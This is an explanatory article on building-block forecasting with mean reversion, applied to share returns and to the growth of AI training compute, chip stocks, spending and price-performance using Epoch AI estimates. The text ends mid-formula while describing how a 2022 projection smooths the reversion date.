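# Building-block forecasting with mean reversion for AI compute and capability trends

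## What the method is and where it comes from

To make a building-block forecast of a long-run quantity, the forecaster splits it into inputs, estimates how fast each input is growing, projects how each growth rate will change, and combines the projected inputs. Investors use the method to estimate share returns over the next decade. Researchers who study the pace of AI progress use it to project training compute, the total calculation used to train one AI model, and from that, what later models will be able to do.

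Building-block forecasts usually also assume mean reversion, which means that a rate far from its long-run average will move back towards that average. Either idea can be used without the other. A forecaster can split a quantity into inputs and extrapolate each at its current pace, or apply mean reversion to the total without splitting it. Splitting the total first helps because an unusually fast trend often comes from a change in one input, such as a spending boom or a new generation of chips, and it is much easier to argue about whether a spending boom can last than about whether "AI progress" can.

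### Three steps and some arithmetic

The forecaster first writes the quantity as a product, say Q = A × B × C. Ideally this equation is true by definition, so that anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the total. The forecaster then gives each input its current growth rate and the long-run past average to which that rate is supposed to return. Finally, the forecaster multiplies the projected inputs together.

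Logarithms make that last step easy because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log Q = log A + log B + log C. Growth over a year is the change in the logarithm over that year, so the growth of Q is the growth of A plus the growth of B plus the growth of C. A forecaster can then change one input's growth rate and immediately see the effect on total growth.

A convenient logarithmic unit for computation is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of a yearly growth factor gives the growth in OOMs a year, so 5× a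 year is 0.70 OOMs a year. Dividing the logarithm of 2, which is 0.30, by 0.70 gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

Of these units, only OOMs can be added. Two inputs that each double every twelve months give a product that doubles every six, so averaging or summing the doubling times gives the wrong answer. Adding percentages is accurate enough when they are small, as in forecasts of share returns, where growth of 2% and growth of 3% compound to 5.06%. Compute grows too fast for this approximation. If spending grows 3.5-fold in a year and each dollar buys 49% more, the percentages sum to 299%, but the true growth is about 420%.

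### The formula for share returns

A shareholder earns money from dividends and from changes in the share price. The price is, by definition, the company's earnings multiplied by the price-earnings ratio (P/E), the number of dollars that investors pay for each dollar of yearly earnings. Price changes therefore come from growth in earnings, from a change in valuation, or from both. Estrada (2025), in *Expected Stock Returns in Bullish Times*, credits the usual forecasting version to a 1991 article by John Bogle, the founder of the fund company Vanguard:

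return ≈ income yield + earnings growth + yearly change in the P/E ratio

The exact expression multiplies the two growth terms and includes dividend growth: return = yield × (1 + dividend growth) + (1 + earnings growth) × (1 + change in P/E) − 1.

For example, a stock market might have a dividend yield of 1.5%, expected earnings growth of 2% a year after inflation, and a P/E of 30 that the forecaster expects to fall to 20 over ten years. That fall is (20/30)^(1/10) − 1, or about −4% a year. The expected real return is then 1.5 + 2 − 4 = −0.5% a year, and the exact formula gives almost the same figure. After ten years, real earnings are up 22%, but the real share price is down 19% because investors pay a third less for each dollar of earnings. Dividends offset most of that loss. If the P/E had stayed at 30, the forecast would have been +3.5%, so the valuation assumption changes the forecast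 by more than the other two inputs combined.

It is also the assumption on which forecasters disagree most. Rangvid (2017), in *What rate of return can we expect over the next decade?*, reports that some leave it out because valuations cannot rise or fall forever, so a rational investor should expect no change. Bogle assumed the P/E would end the decade at its average for the preceding thirty years. Rangvid assumes that valuation reverts over ten years to its mean of the past twenty, on the evidence that such ratios do drift back slowly. Hoang and Ruthbah (2023), in *Long-Term Capital Market Assumptions*, allow twenty years for full reversion, which in the example would halve the yearly drag to 2% and raise the forecast from −0.5% to +1.5%. Bogle, Rangvid, and Hoang and Ruthbah agree on the direction of reversion, but their forecasts depend on the average and speed they choose, and both choices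 are matters of judgement.

Hoang and Ruthbah treat earnings growth differently, forecasting it from its own history, partly because earlier research had found that fast long-run earnings growth persists no more than would be expected by chance. So even if a company sector's earnings grew fast over the past decade, the forecast for the next decade is roughly the historical median.

The formula can also be run backwards to find what an optimistic forecast assumes. In June 2025 the US market had a dividend yield of 1.3% and a P/E of 27.0, and shares had returned 13.3% a year over the previous ten years. By Estrada's arithmetic, an investor who expected about the same return over the next ten had to assume earnings growth of 9 to 10% a year and a final P/E of 35. The long-run averages were 4.2% and 16.0. (These figures include inflation.) If both inputs went to their averages instead, the return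 would be 0.4% a year. The same calculation for the end of 1999 gave −2% a year, and the actual return was −0.7%. A claim that training compute will grow another ten-thousandfold by some date can be checked the same way, by working out how much spending it would require and how good the chips would have to be.

Estimating inputs separately does not make them independent. In share data for ten-year periods since the 1870s, Estrada found a correlation of about −0.5 between earnings growth and the change in P/E, meaning that valuations tended to fall when earnings grew quickly. In AI forecasting too, a forecaster who puts an optimistic number on every input may be describing a combination that rarely happens.

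### What reverts: the level or the growth rate

The formula in the share example assumes that both the level of valuation and the growth rate of earnings revert. The P/E falls from 30 back to 20, so investors lose everything they gained when it rose. Earnings growth returns to its average rate, but companies keep the increases in earnings they have already achieved. The gloomy results come from the reversion in valuation.

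Forecasts of compute use the other sort. What reverts is the growth rate, so the level keeps rising, only more slowly. The chip market gives a picture of it. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing at roughly 6× a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024. Measured in OOMs the rate has nearly halved, from 0.78 to 0.40 a year. Sales of computing power have nonetheless gone on multiplying from a higher and higher base. (Two readings do not show that 2.5× is any sort of average to which the market returns. They show only what a slowdown in growth does, and does not do, to the level.)

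An invented case shows how much hangs on the distinction. Suppose that an input has a long-run average growth of 0.3 OOMs a year, and that for the last four years it has grown at 0.7. It now stands 1.6 OOMs, or about forty times, above the line that the old trend would have reached. Here are three forecasts for the next ten years:

| Assumption | Growth over ten years | Position against the old trend line at the end |
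|---|---|---|
| The fast trend continues | 7.0 OOMs | 5.6 OOMs above |
| The growth rate returns to average at once | 3.0 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs above |
| The level returns to the old trend line | 1.4 OOMs | on it |

The last two rows both describe "mean reversion", but they differ by a factor of forty. When a forecast of AI progress uses the term, readers should check which meaning is intended before looking at the numbers.

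The growth-rate version seems more natural for most inputs to compute, because better chip designs and training methods stay known once engineers have them. If any input could behave like a P/E ratio, it would be spending. A company can cut next year's budget below this year's, much as investors can decide to pay less for a dollar of earnings, and spending on AI cannot outgrow the whole economy indefinitely.

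Statisticians use a similar phrase, regression to the mean, for a selection effect that involves no change in the quantity being measured. Suppose a researcher measures the growth of twenty inputs, each with some error, and picks the fastest. That input probably owes part of its rank to an upward error, so a second, independent measurement of the same period will tend to be lower, even though growth has not slowed. A forecaster who singles out an input for its rapid recent growth should therefore expect better data to lower the figure, and should not treat that revision as the start of a slowdown.

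A random walk with drift is also easy to confuse with mean reversion. In such a series, the logarithm of the level rises each year by a fixed average step, the drift, plus a random shock. Gains from a lucky year persist, and the series has no trend line to return to, so the third row of the table cannot apply to it. Gains also persist under growth-rate reversion, but the two processes lead to different forecasts after a fast year. In a random walk with drift, the best forecast for next year's growth is the drift, however fast this year was. Under gradual growth-rate reversion, a fast year is evidence of a fast spell that will take some time to fade, so the forecast for next year's growth is between the current rate and the average. It is hard to tell the two apart by statistics alone with only ten or fifteen yearly observations, which is about what the modern AI record contains.

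### The version for AI

The AI counterpart of the share-return formula is

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is the money a developer puts into computing for a training run, and price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Multiplying them gives a speed in FLOP per second. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, so calculating it also requires how long the chips run and the share of their top speed they achieve in practice. If both stay constant, they don't affect the growth rates. But developers have been training for longer, so the breakdown of compute growth has to account for the extra time.

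Chips of different makes and years run at different speeds, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert chips to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. The H100 was the chip behind the 2023 surge in capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts chips using their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, and gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million.

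Multiplying the first two terms gives physical compute, the number of FLOP the machines perform. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. In OOMs per year, that is 0.54 + 0.17 = 0.71, close to the 0.70 observed for training compute. The match is partly luck, because the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023, while the compute figure goes back to 2020.

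Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises as researchers find better network designs, training recipes and ways to use data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the example of a compute requirement that halves every year, which doubles effective compute every year even if nobody buys more chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the requirement for language models halves about every eight months, which is a gain of 0.45 OOMs a year. With that figure, the three inputs together would add 1.16 OOMs a year, or nearly 15×, though the estimates come from different periods and the sum is meant to illustrate the method.

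Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. An early definition, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), compared training a model in 2018 with scaling up 2012 models by brute force until they matched its performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that calculating effective compute requires choosing a measure of performance, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text, and that different measures can give different amounts for the same model.

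A single multiplier also hides how the gain from a new method can vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs compute C to reach some performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C), which may be modest for a small model and large for a big one. The multiplier can then appear to grow from year to year merely because developers are training bigger models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, adds that better algorithms may do more to make existing AI capabilities cheaper than to create new ones, and effective compute does not separate the two effects. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a workable simplification, which the major AI laboratories also use for planning.

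## Splitting compute growth into inputs and measuring each one

"Compute" can mean several different quantities, and a forecaster has to pick one before deciding how to split it. Someone who wants to know what next year's best model will be able to do needs the size of the largest training runs. Someone who wants to know how many AI agents could run at once needs the world's total stock of chips. The growth rates are far apart:

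| Quantity | Growth a year | OOMs a year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs for language models | 5× | 0.70 | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4× | 0.60 | 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 0.52 | since August 2024 |
| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | about 3× | 0.48 | 2025 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | since 2024 |

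The rates for training runs and chip sales come from Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026. The data-centre rate is converted from the seven-month doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The rates for OpenAI and the world stock come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes the company estimates as tentative.

If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year, then over five years training compute will grow about 3,100-fold and chip sales about 98-fold. A forecaster who applied the growth rate of chip sales to training runs would therefore end up 32 times too low. Training runs have outgrown the stock of chips because developers have made them longer and because the leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips.

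A single company's compute also has parts that grow at different rates. Developers use chips for research, including training, and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year while the share used for research falls from 60% to 45%, its research compute only triples. Data on research compute are poor. Epoch AI has separated it from other spending for just three developers, Anthropic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and the figures for Anthropic come from press reports.

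### Ways to split training compute

The most physical split follows what happens in the data centre:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a run achieves in practice. Splitting compute growth into inputs is useful when the likely constraint comes from engineering, such as how long a training run can last before newer chips and methods overtake it.

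If money is the likely constraint, it is easier to write training compute as spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. The forecaster can then estimate how much a developer could raise or earn and compare that amount with the size of the economy.

A split for the case where chip factories are the constraint starts from the whole industry:

leading developer's computing power = world stock of chips × average speed per chip × developer's share

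The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, takes this approach. OpenAI's recent growth shows why a company's share of the world's compute should be measured separately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× in 2025 while the world's grew about 3×, so OpenAI's share grew by a third. In OOMs, 0.48 of OpenAI's growth came from the growth of the industry and 0.12, about a fifth of the total, came from taking share from other users of chips. This second source of growth is limited because a share cannot exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing by a third more than the industry each year, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A forecaster who extrapolated OpenAI's 4× growth without splitting it would have no reason to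 notice this limit.

A good split has to be complete, which means that its inputs multiply to give the whole target. The industry split is incomplete if the target is the compute used in a developer's largest training run. It gives the developer's total compute, so the forecaster still needs the fraction of chips used for that run, how long they are used, and their utilisation. If a company moves chips from research to serving customers, its total compute can grow quickly while its largest run stays the same size.

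Each source of growth should also appear in only one input. If the cost of a training run includes the full purchase price of the chips, training time is a separate input. But if it includes only the portion of the chips' life that the run uses up, as in Epoch AI's series on training costs, a run twice as long costs twice as much, so the cost already accounts for time. Multiplying by training time would then count the growth in run length twice. At Epoch AI's estimated growth in training time of 1.53× a year, this mistake would inflate a five-year forecast more than eightfold. Similarly, H100-equivalents already account for chip speed, so multiplying them by the speed of newer chips counts the improvement twice.

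Finally, each input needs its own data. If a forecaster calculates price-performance by dividing known compute by known spending, the two inputs will always multiply to the known compute, so the match is no evidence that either input is correct. Some published figures are also partly inferred rather than measured. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, or about 3× a year. It has not disclosed which chips are in them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to estimate them from Nvidia's sales. For example, an H100 needs 1,500 watts in a data centre and an older A100 needs 1,000. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of each, the method assigns 60% of any new power to H100s, and an extra 100 megawatts would hold 40,000 of each chip. So in the estimate that OpenAI's compute grew 4× a year,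 the 3× comes from OpenAI's own disclosure, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from the improvement in the average Nvidia customer's chips. If OpenAI received new chips earlier than other customers, its compute grew faster than the estimate.

### Epoch AI's breakdown of the largest training runs

Epoch AI has applied the physical split to models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute, starting in 2018. For each input, its analysts fitted a straight line to the input's logarithm over time. They repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the slope varied. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of those repeats, and the shares are calculated from the middle estimates.

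| Input | Growth a year | Range | OOMs a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.23 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.18 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.15 | 27% |

The shares have to come from logarithms because the growth factors multiply. An input that did not grow has a factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its share is zero. For the number of chips, the logarithm of the growth factor is 0.23. Dividing that by 0.56, the sum of the logarithms for all the inputs, gives a share of 41%.

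Faster chips accounted for only about a quarter of the growth. Most of it came from buying or renting more chips and running them for longer. The ranking depends somewhat on which models count as the frontier. When Epoch AI used the top five models instead of the top ten, the share of growth from the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in speed per chip from 1.4× to 1.6× a year.

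The growth rates of the three inputs multiply to 3.6× a year, but Epoch AI's direct estimate for the training compute of the same group of models is 4.17×. Compounded over five years, that gap would make a forecast built from the inputs too low by half. Rising utilisation, which the breakdown leaves out, could explain most of the gap. It grew about 1.1× a year among the models for which Epoch AI had figures, but there were only 22 of them, and the range runs from no growth to 1.2×.

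The gap comes from missing data. Developers disclose different things about different models, so the lines for training time and number of chips are fitted to different sets of models. If all the lines were fitted to the same models, the least-squares slopes of the inputs' logarithms would add up exactly to the slope of their sum. Epoch AI checked this by multiplying the inputs only for models with data on all three. Even without utilisation, the product grew 4.27× a year, and the difference from 4.17× was well within the margin of error.

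A forecaster using the breakdown should therefore take the total from the direct estimate and only the shares from the inputs. Keeping the shares fixed and scaling the sum up to 4.17× gives about 1.78× for the number of chips, 1.60× for training time and 1.46× for speed per chip. This assumes that missing data lowered all three in proportion, which nobody has shown. Applying the same shares to the 5× growth in language models since 2020 also assumes that the mix has not changed.

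### When splitting makes an estimate more accurate

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested whether people estimate better when they split a quantity into parts. They randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered questions directly, and the other estimated the parts of each answer. Estimating the parts gave more accurate answers, especially on questions about which people knew little.

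MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting an estimate into parts helps mainly when the answer is extreme and very uncertain. In two earlier studies that they reanalysed, splitting had improved accuracy on nine such problems but not on six more ordinary ones. They found the same pattern in 1,078 new estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Splitting often made the estimates worse on problems without extreme and uncertain answers.

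The arithmetic of errors helps explain this. In logarithms, the error in the total is the sum of the errors in the inputs. If three inputs each have a typical error of 0.1 OOMs and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17 OOMs. If all three are off by 0.1 in the same direction, the total is off by 0.3. Splitting therefore helps only when this combined error is smaller than the error of a direct guess. That can happen when someone has no feel for a total in the billions but knows its parts quite well. If they already have a decent idea of the total, splitting it can make their estimate worse.

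By this standard, splitting does not improve the estimate of how fast training compute has been growing. Epoch AI's direct estimate ranges from 3.74× to 4.62×, a width of 0.09 OOMs. The product of the three inputs ranges from 3.58× to 4.93×, a width of 0.14 OOMs, or about 50% wider. Total compute is recorded for more models than the inputs are, so measuring it directly is better.

The future total is much more like the questions on which splitting helped. It is very large, nobody can measure it, and forecasters know useful things about its parts, such as chip makers' plans and developers' budgets. This is an argument by analogy, since the participants were making one-off judgements, not extrapolating growth rates. Still, it suggests using the direct trend to estimate the current rate and the inputs to judge how that rate will change.

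### Spending and price-performance today

On Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training grows 3.5× a year. In its series on large-scale models going back to 2016, the rate is 2.4×. The two probably cover different models and years. In the breakdown since 2018, the number of chips and training time together grew 2.6× a year. If the price of an hour on one chip had stayed constant, spending would also have grown 2.6× a year, which is close to the 2.4× figure. The 3.5× figure, combined with better price-performance, matches the faster growth in compute since 2020. Pairing 2.4× spending growth with 5× compute growth would be inconsistent unless price-performance doubled every year.

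Epoch AI calculates price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, price-performance grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its successor generation, Blackwell. The three years contain one big change of chip generation, so the average depends heavily on how much of that change the measurement period covers.

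The mix of sellers also affects the average. Google and Amazon design their own chips and get them from manufacturers at close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin. At the prices Epoch AI uses, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. If Google made more chips for itself and Nvidia sold fewer, average price-performance would rise even with no change in the chips or in the prices outside customers pay.

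Chips are also only part of the cost of training. According to Epoch AI, about half goes on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, and the rest on other hardware and energy. Suppose chips provide 49% more compute per dollar after a year, while the other costs per unit of compute stay the same. The total cost of a unit of compute falls to 0.5/1.49 + 0.5 = 0.84 of its previous level, so a dollar buys only 20% more compute. The other costs have probably fallen too, so 20% is a low estimate, but applying 49% to the whole budget assumes that they fell as fast as the cost of chips.

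The latest figures for individual companies cover all their compute, including inference. As of November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its recent findings. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Anthropic's published accounts provide a check on the 4×. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts spending on computing power at 251% of sales of $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, and 48% of sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Spending therefore rose from $0.94 billion to $5.6 billion, which is 5.9-fold in five quarters, or 4.1× a year. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) gives infrastructure spending of $7.3 billion for the whole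 of 2025, which also fits. OpenAI's rate agrees with the testimony of its president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

Compute has not necessarily grown in step with this spending. Both companies rent most of their chips, and rental prices can rise even while new chips become better value. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* reports that demand outran those bookings, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. Multiplying Anthropic's 4× spending growth by 1.49 gives compute growth of 6× a year, but this ignores the shortage. Dividing the spending growth by 1.3 to account for higher rents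 gives 3×, but this ignores the better chips that a renter gets over time. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

Spending by the largest technology companies has sped up too. In Epoch AI's analysis of May 2026, the capital expenditure of the big cloud companies was growing by about 70% a year. Multiplying that growth, 1.7×, by 1.49 gives 2.5×, exactly the growth in the computing power of new chips. By the third quarter, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft were spending $230 billion a quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). The same multiplication now gives 3.2×. Chip sales may speed up to match, so the sales figures are worth watching, but capital expenditure doesn't measure them because it also pays for land, buildings and power, often well before any chips arrive.

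### How the period and the choice of models change the average

Mean reversion needs a long-run average, and there are several estimates of one for training compute growth. Epoch AI's headline figure for all notable models since 2010 is 4.4× a year, but its regression results give 4.7×. Its 2024 review found growth of 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024 for models in the top ten, but 4.2× after 2018. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017, while compute for the ten largest grew about 5× a year after mid-2020.

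The high figures mostly reflect catching up. Early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems of the time, so developers could scale them up quickly using existing chips and methods. Around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, language models became the largest systems, and their growth slowed to the frontier's rate. Epoch AI suggests that something similar may have happened to the whole field before 2018, when researchers' experiments were small relative to the available hardware, though it is not confident in this explanation. If this explanation is right, 9.5× and the pre-2018 rates are poor estimates of the long-run average, because the conditions that allowed them are gone.

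The post-2018 figure depends heavily on whether it includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from DeepMind. They were unusual in that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.2× per year without them and 3.3× with them, because two very large models at the start of the period make the fitted trend less steep. Over ten years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of 11. Letting the fitted line jump in 2018, as well as change slope, raises the estimates to 4.8× without the two programs and 4.4× with them.

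The problem may have been in the data. Epoch AI's later table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for GNMT, a Google translation system from the previous year. AlphaGo Zero is therefore no longer an outlier. Epoch AI has evidently revised the estimate or changed what it counts. When one or two observations change a growth rate this much, checking them is more useful than deciding whether to include them in the average.

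The dashboard's estimate of 5× a year since 2020 is the usual starting point for forecasts of language models. Epoch AI gives it a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×, and over five years the ends of that interval differ by a factor of 7.6. Comparing two record-holders gives a rate near the lower end. GPT-3 used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025, a 1,600-fold rise, or 4.2× a year. A line through the top five models depends less on any single model, so 5× is the better estimate of the trend. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so using 5× as the rate for 2026 assumes that the earlier trend has continued.

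### Stocks, flows and the slowdown after 2023

Average long-run growth in chip sales is much higher if it includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips, than if it starts in 2024. Growth has since dropped to about 2.5× a year, and it is not yet clear whether it is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some sign of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by July 2026, so any slowdown may just reflect a gap between generations. This is plausible because price-performance has improved unevenly in the past.

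Older reports can make the slowdown look different because they measure another quantity. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian news item on Epoch AI's earlier estimate, gives growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 for total available capacity. That figure is for a stock, the sum of all chips so far, while the 2.5× is for a flow, the chips sold in each quarter. The earlier series also had data for Nvidia and Google from 2022 but for other designers only from 2024, which makes capacity seem to grow faster than it did unless analysts correct for it.

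Even with perfect data, a stock and a flow can grow at different rates for years. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and adds 200 in the next year, so that the stock triples. After that, yearly sales grow steadily at 2.5×:

| Year | Sales | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 3.00× |
| 2 | 500 | 800 | 2.67× |
| 3 | 1,250 | 2,050 | 2.56× |
| 4 | 3,125 | 5,175 | 2.52× |

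The stock's growth rate falls every year even though sales growth never slows. The stock was small at first compared with one year's sales, so its growth rate starts high and takes time to fall to that of sales. Something like this may be happening to AI chips, whose stock tripled in 2025 while the computing power of newly installed chips grew 2.7×. A forecaster who looked only at the stock could mistake its slowing growth for a slowdown in chip production and then apply mean reversion to production as well, which would count the same slowdown twice.

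It also takes time to install chips after a sale. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11% of the world's working AI compute in the first case and 14% in the second. A constant delay has little effect on growth rates, but if the delay shortens, the working stock will temporarily grow faster than it would from sales alone.

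### Choosing the unit

Even for the same chips and dates, the growth rate depends on how the analyst measures compute. H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, which a chip reaches only if it never has to wait for data. During inference, especially when an AI agent works through a long task, chips spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. Epoch AI therefore built an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once.

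The index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian report on the results, covers the stock of all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, that stock grew 2.6× in peak 8-bit operations and 4.6× (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×) in capacity for this kind of inference, a difference of 0.25 OOMs in one year.

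Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory and better connections between chips. Blackwell chips made up half of the stock's peak speed but 73% of its inference capacity. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 can do the inference work of eight H200s, the version of the H100 with more memory. These figures are calculated from the hardware's specifications. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, it reached about half of the predicted throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected, but a test of one chip on one model isn't enough to tell whether they do.

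Epoch AI does not expect 4.6× growth to last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, so sales of new capacity were already growing more slowly than total installed capacity. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200, should raise inference capacity per chip about 2.2×, far less than the eightfold increase from the previous step.

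Peak speed adjusted for utilisation is still the natural unit for forecasting training runs, because training compute is a count of FLOP. Inference capacity is closer to the target when forecasting how much work AI agents could do, although one year dominated by an unusually large hardware improvement gives no long-run average. Price-performance has to be measured in the same unit as the forecast. A forecaster who multiplied spending by peak operations per dollar and treated the result as inference capacity would have missed more than a third of the past year's growth in OOMs, and would not have seen that the gain came mostly from one generation of chips.

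## Deciding when and how fast growth reverts

Once a forecaster knows an input's current growth rate and its long-run average, they have to decide how growth moves from one to the other. They can set a date on which the fast trend ends, let the gap close gradually, or look for a specific limit that will slow the input's growth. This choice often affects the forecast more than the measurements do. If training compute kept growing 5× a year (0.70 OOMs), it would grow ten-million-fold in ten years. If growth fell tomorrow to 0.18 OOMs a year, a doubling every 20 months, compute would grow about 63-fold over the same period.

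### Setting a reversion date

If growth drops suddenly from its current rate g₀ to its long-run average m after R years, total growth over T years is g₀R + m(T − R). With the two rates above, total growth over the decade is 3.9 OOMs if the fast trend lasts four more years and 6.0 OOMs if it lasts eight.

Epoch AI used a smoothed version of this method in 2022 to project training compute as far as 2080. Its analysts had found that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The older rate roughly matches Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. The analysts assumed that growth would eventually slow to that older rate. They did not split compute into inputs such as spending and chip prices, so these affected the projection only through the reversion date.

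The dates are based on how long anyone could pay for the growth in compute. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) examined this question for the trend OpenAI had just reported, in which the compute used in the largest experiments doubled every 3.5 months. That is about 10× a year, while the cost of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

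Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, then the largest experiment. He set the spending ceiling at $20 billion for companies, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Companies would reach their ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, which gives Carey's outer limit of ten years.

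Carey made a small arithmetic error. The growth rate of cost is that of compute minus the rate of price decline, both in OOMs a year, but Carey subtracted one of these rates from the number of years per OOM. With the correct calculation, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, so the government would reach its ceiling about five months sooner.

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before them. Another 3.7 years at the reported pace would have taken the largest experiment to about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2022. Grok 4, released in 2025, used about half that. The ceiling was not fixed either. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, though that covers much more than one experiment.

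Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with its own slower trend and got three scenarios:

| Hardware progress | Time for computing to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast trend lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 years | very few | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Moderate | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Fast | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights are best guesses. The scenarios look quite different, but they all allow spending to grow by a little over 4 OOMs, roughly from $10 million to $200 billion. In the moderate case, for example, compute grows 0.60 OOMs a year while its price falls 0.14, so spending grows 0.46. Nine years of that is 4.1 OOMs, and specialised chips account for the other three years of growth. The spread of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about chips, and leaves out the possibility that investors stop paying long before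 they run out of money.

In the simulation, growth slides from the fast rate to the slow one. The rate in year t is g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), where the weight on the fast trend is

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

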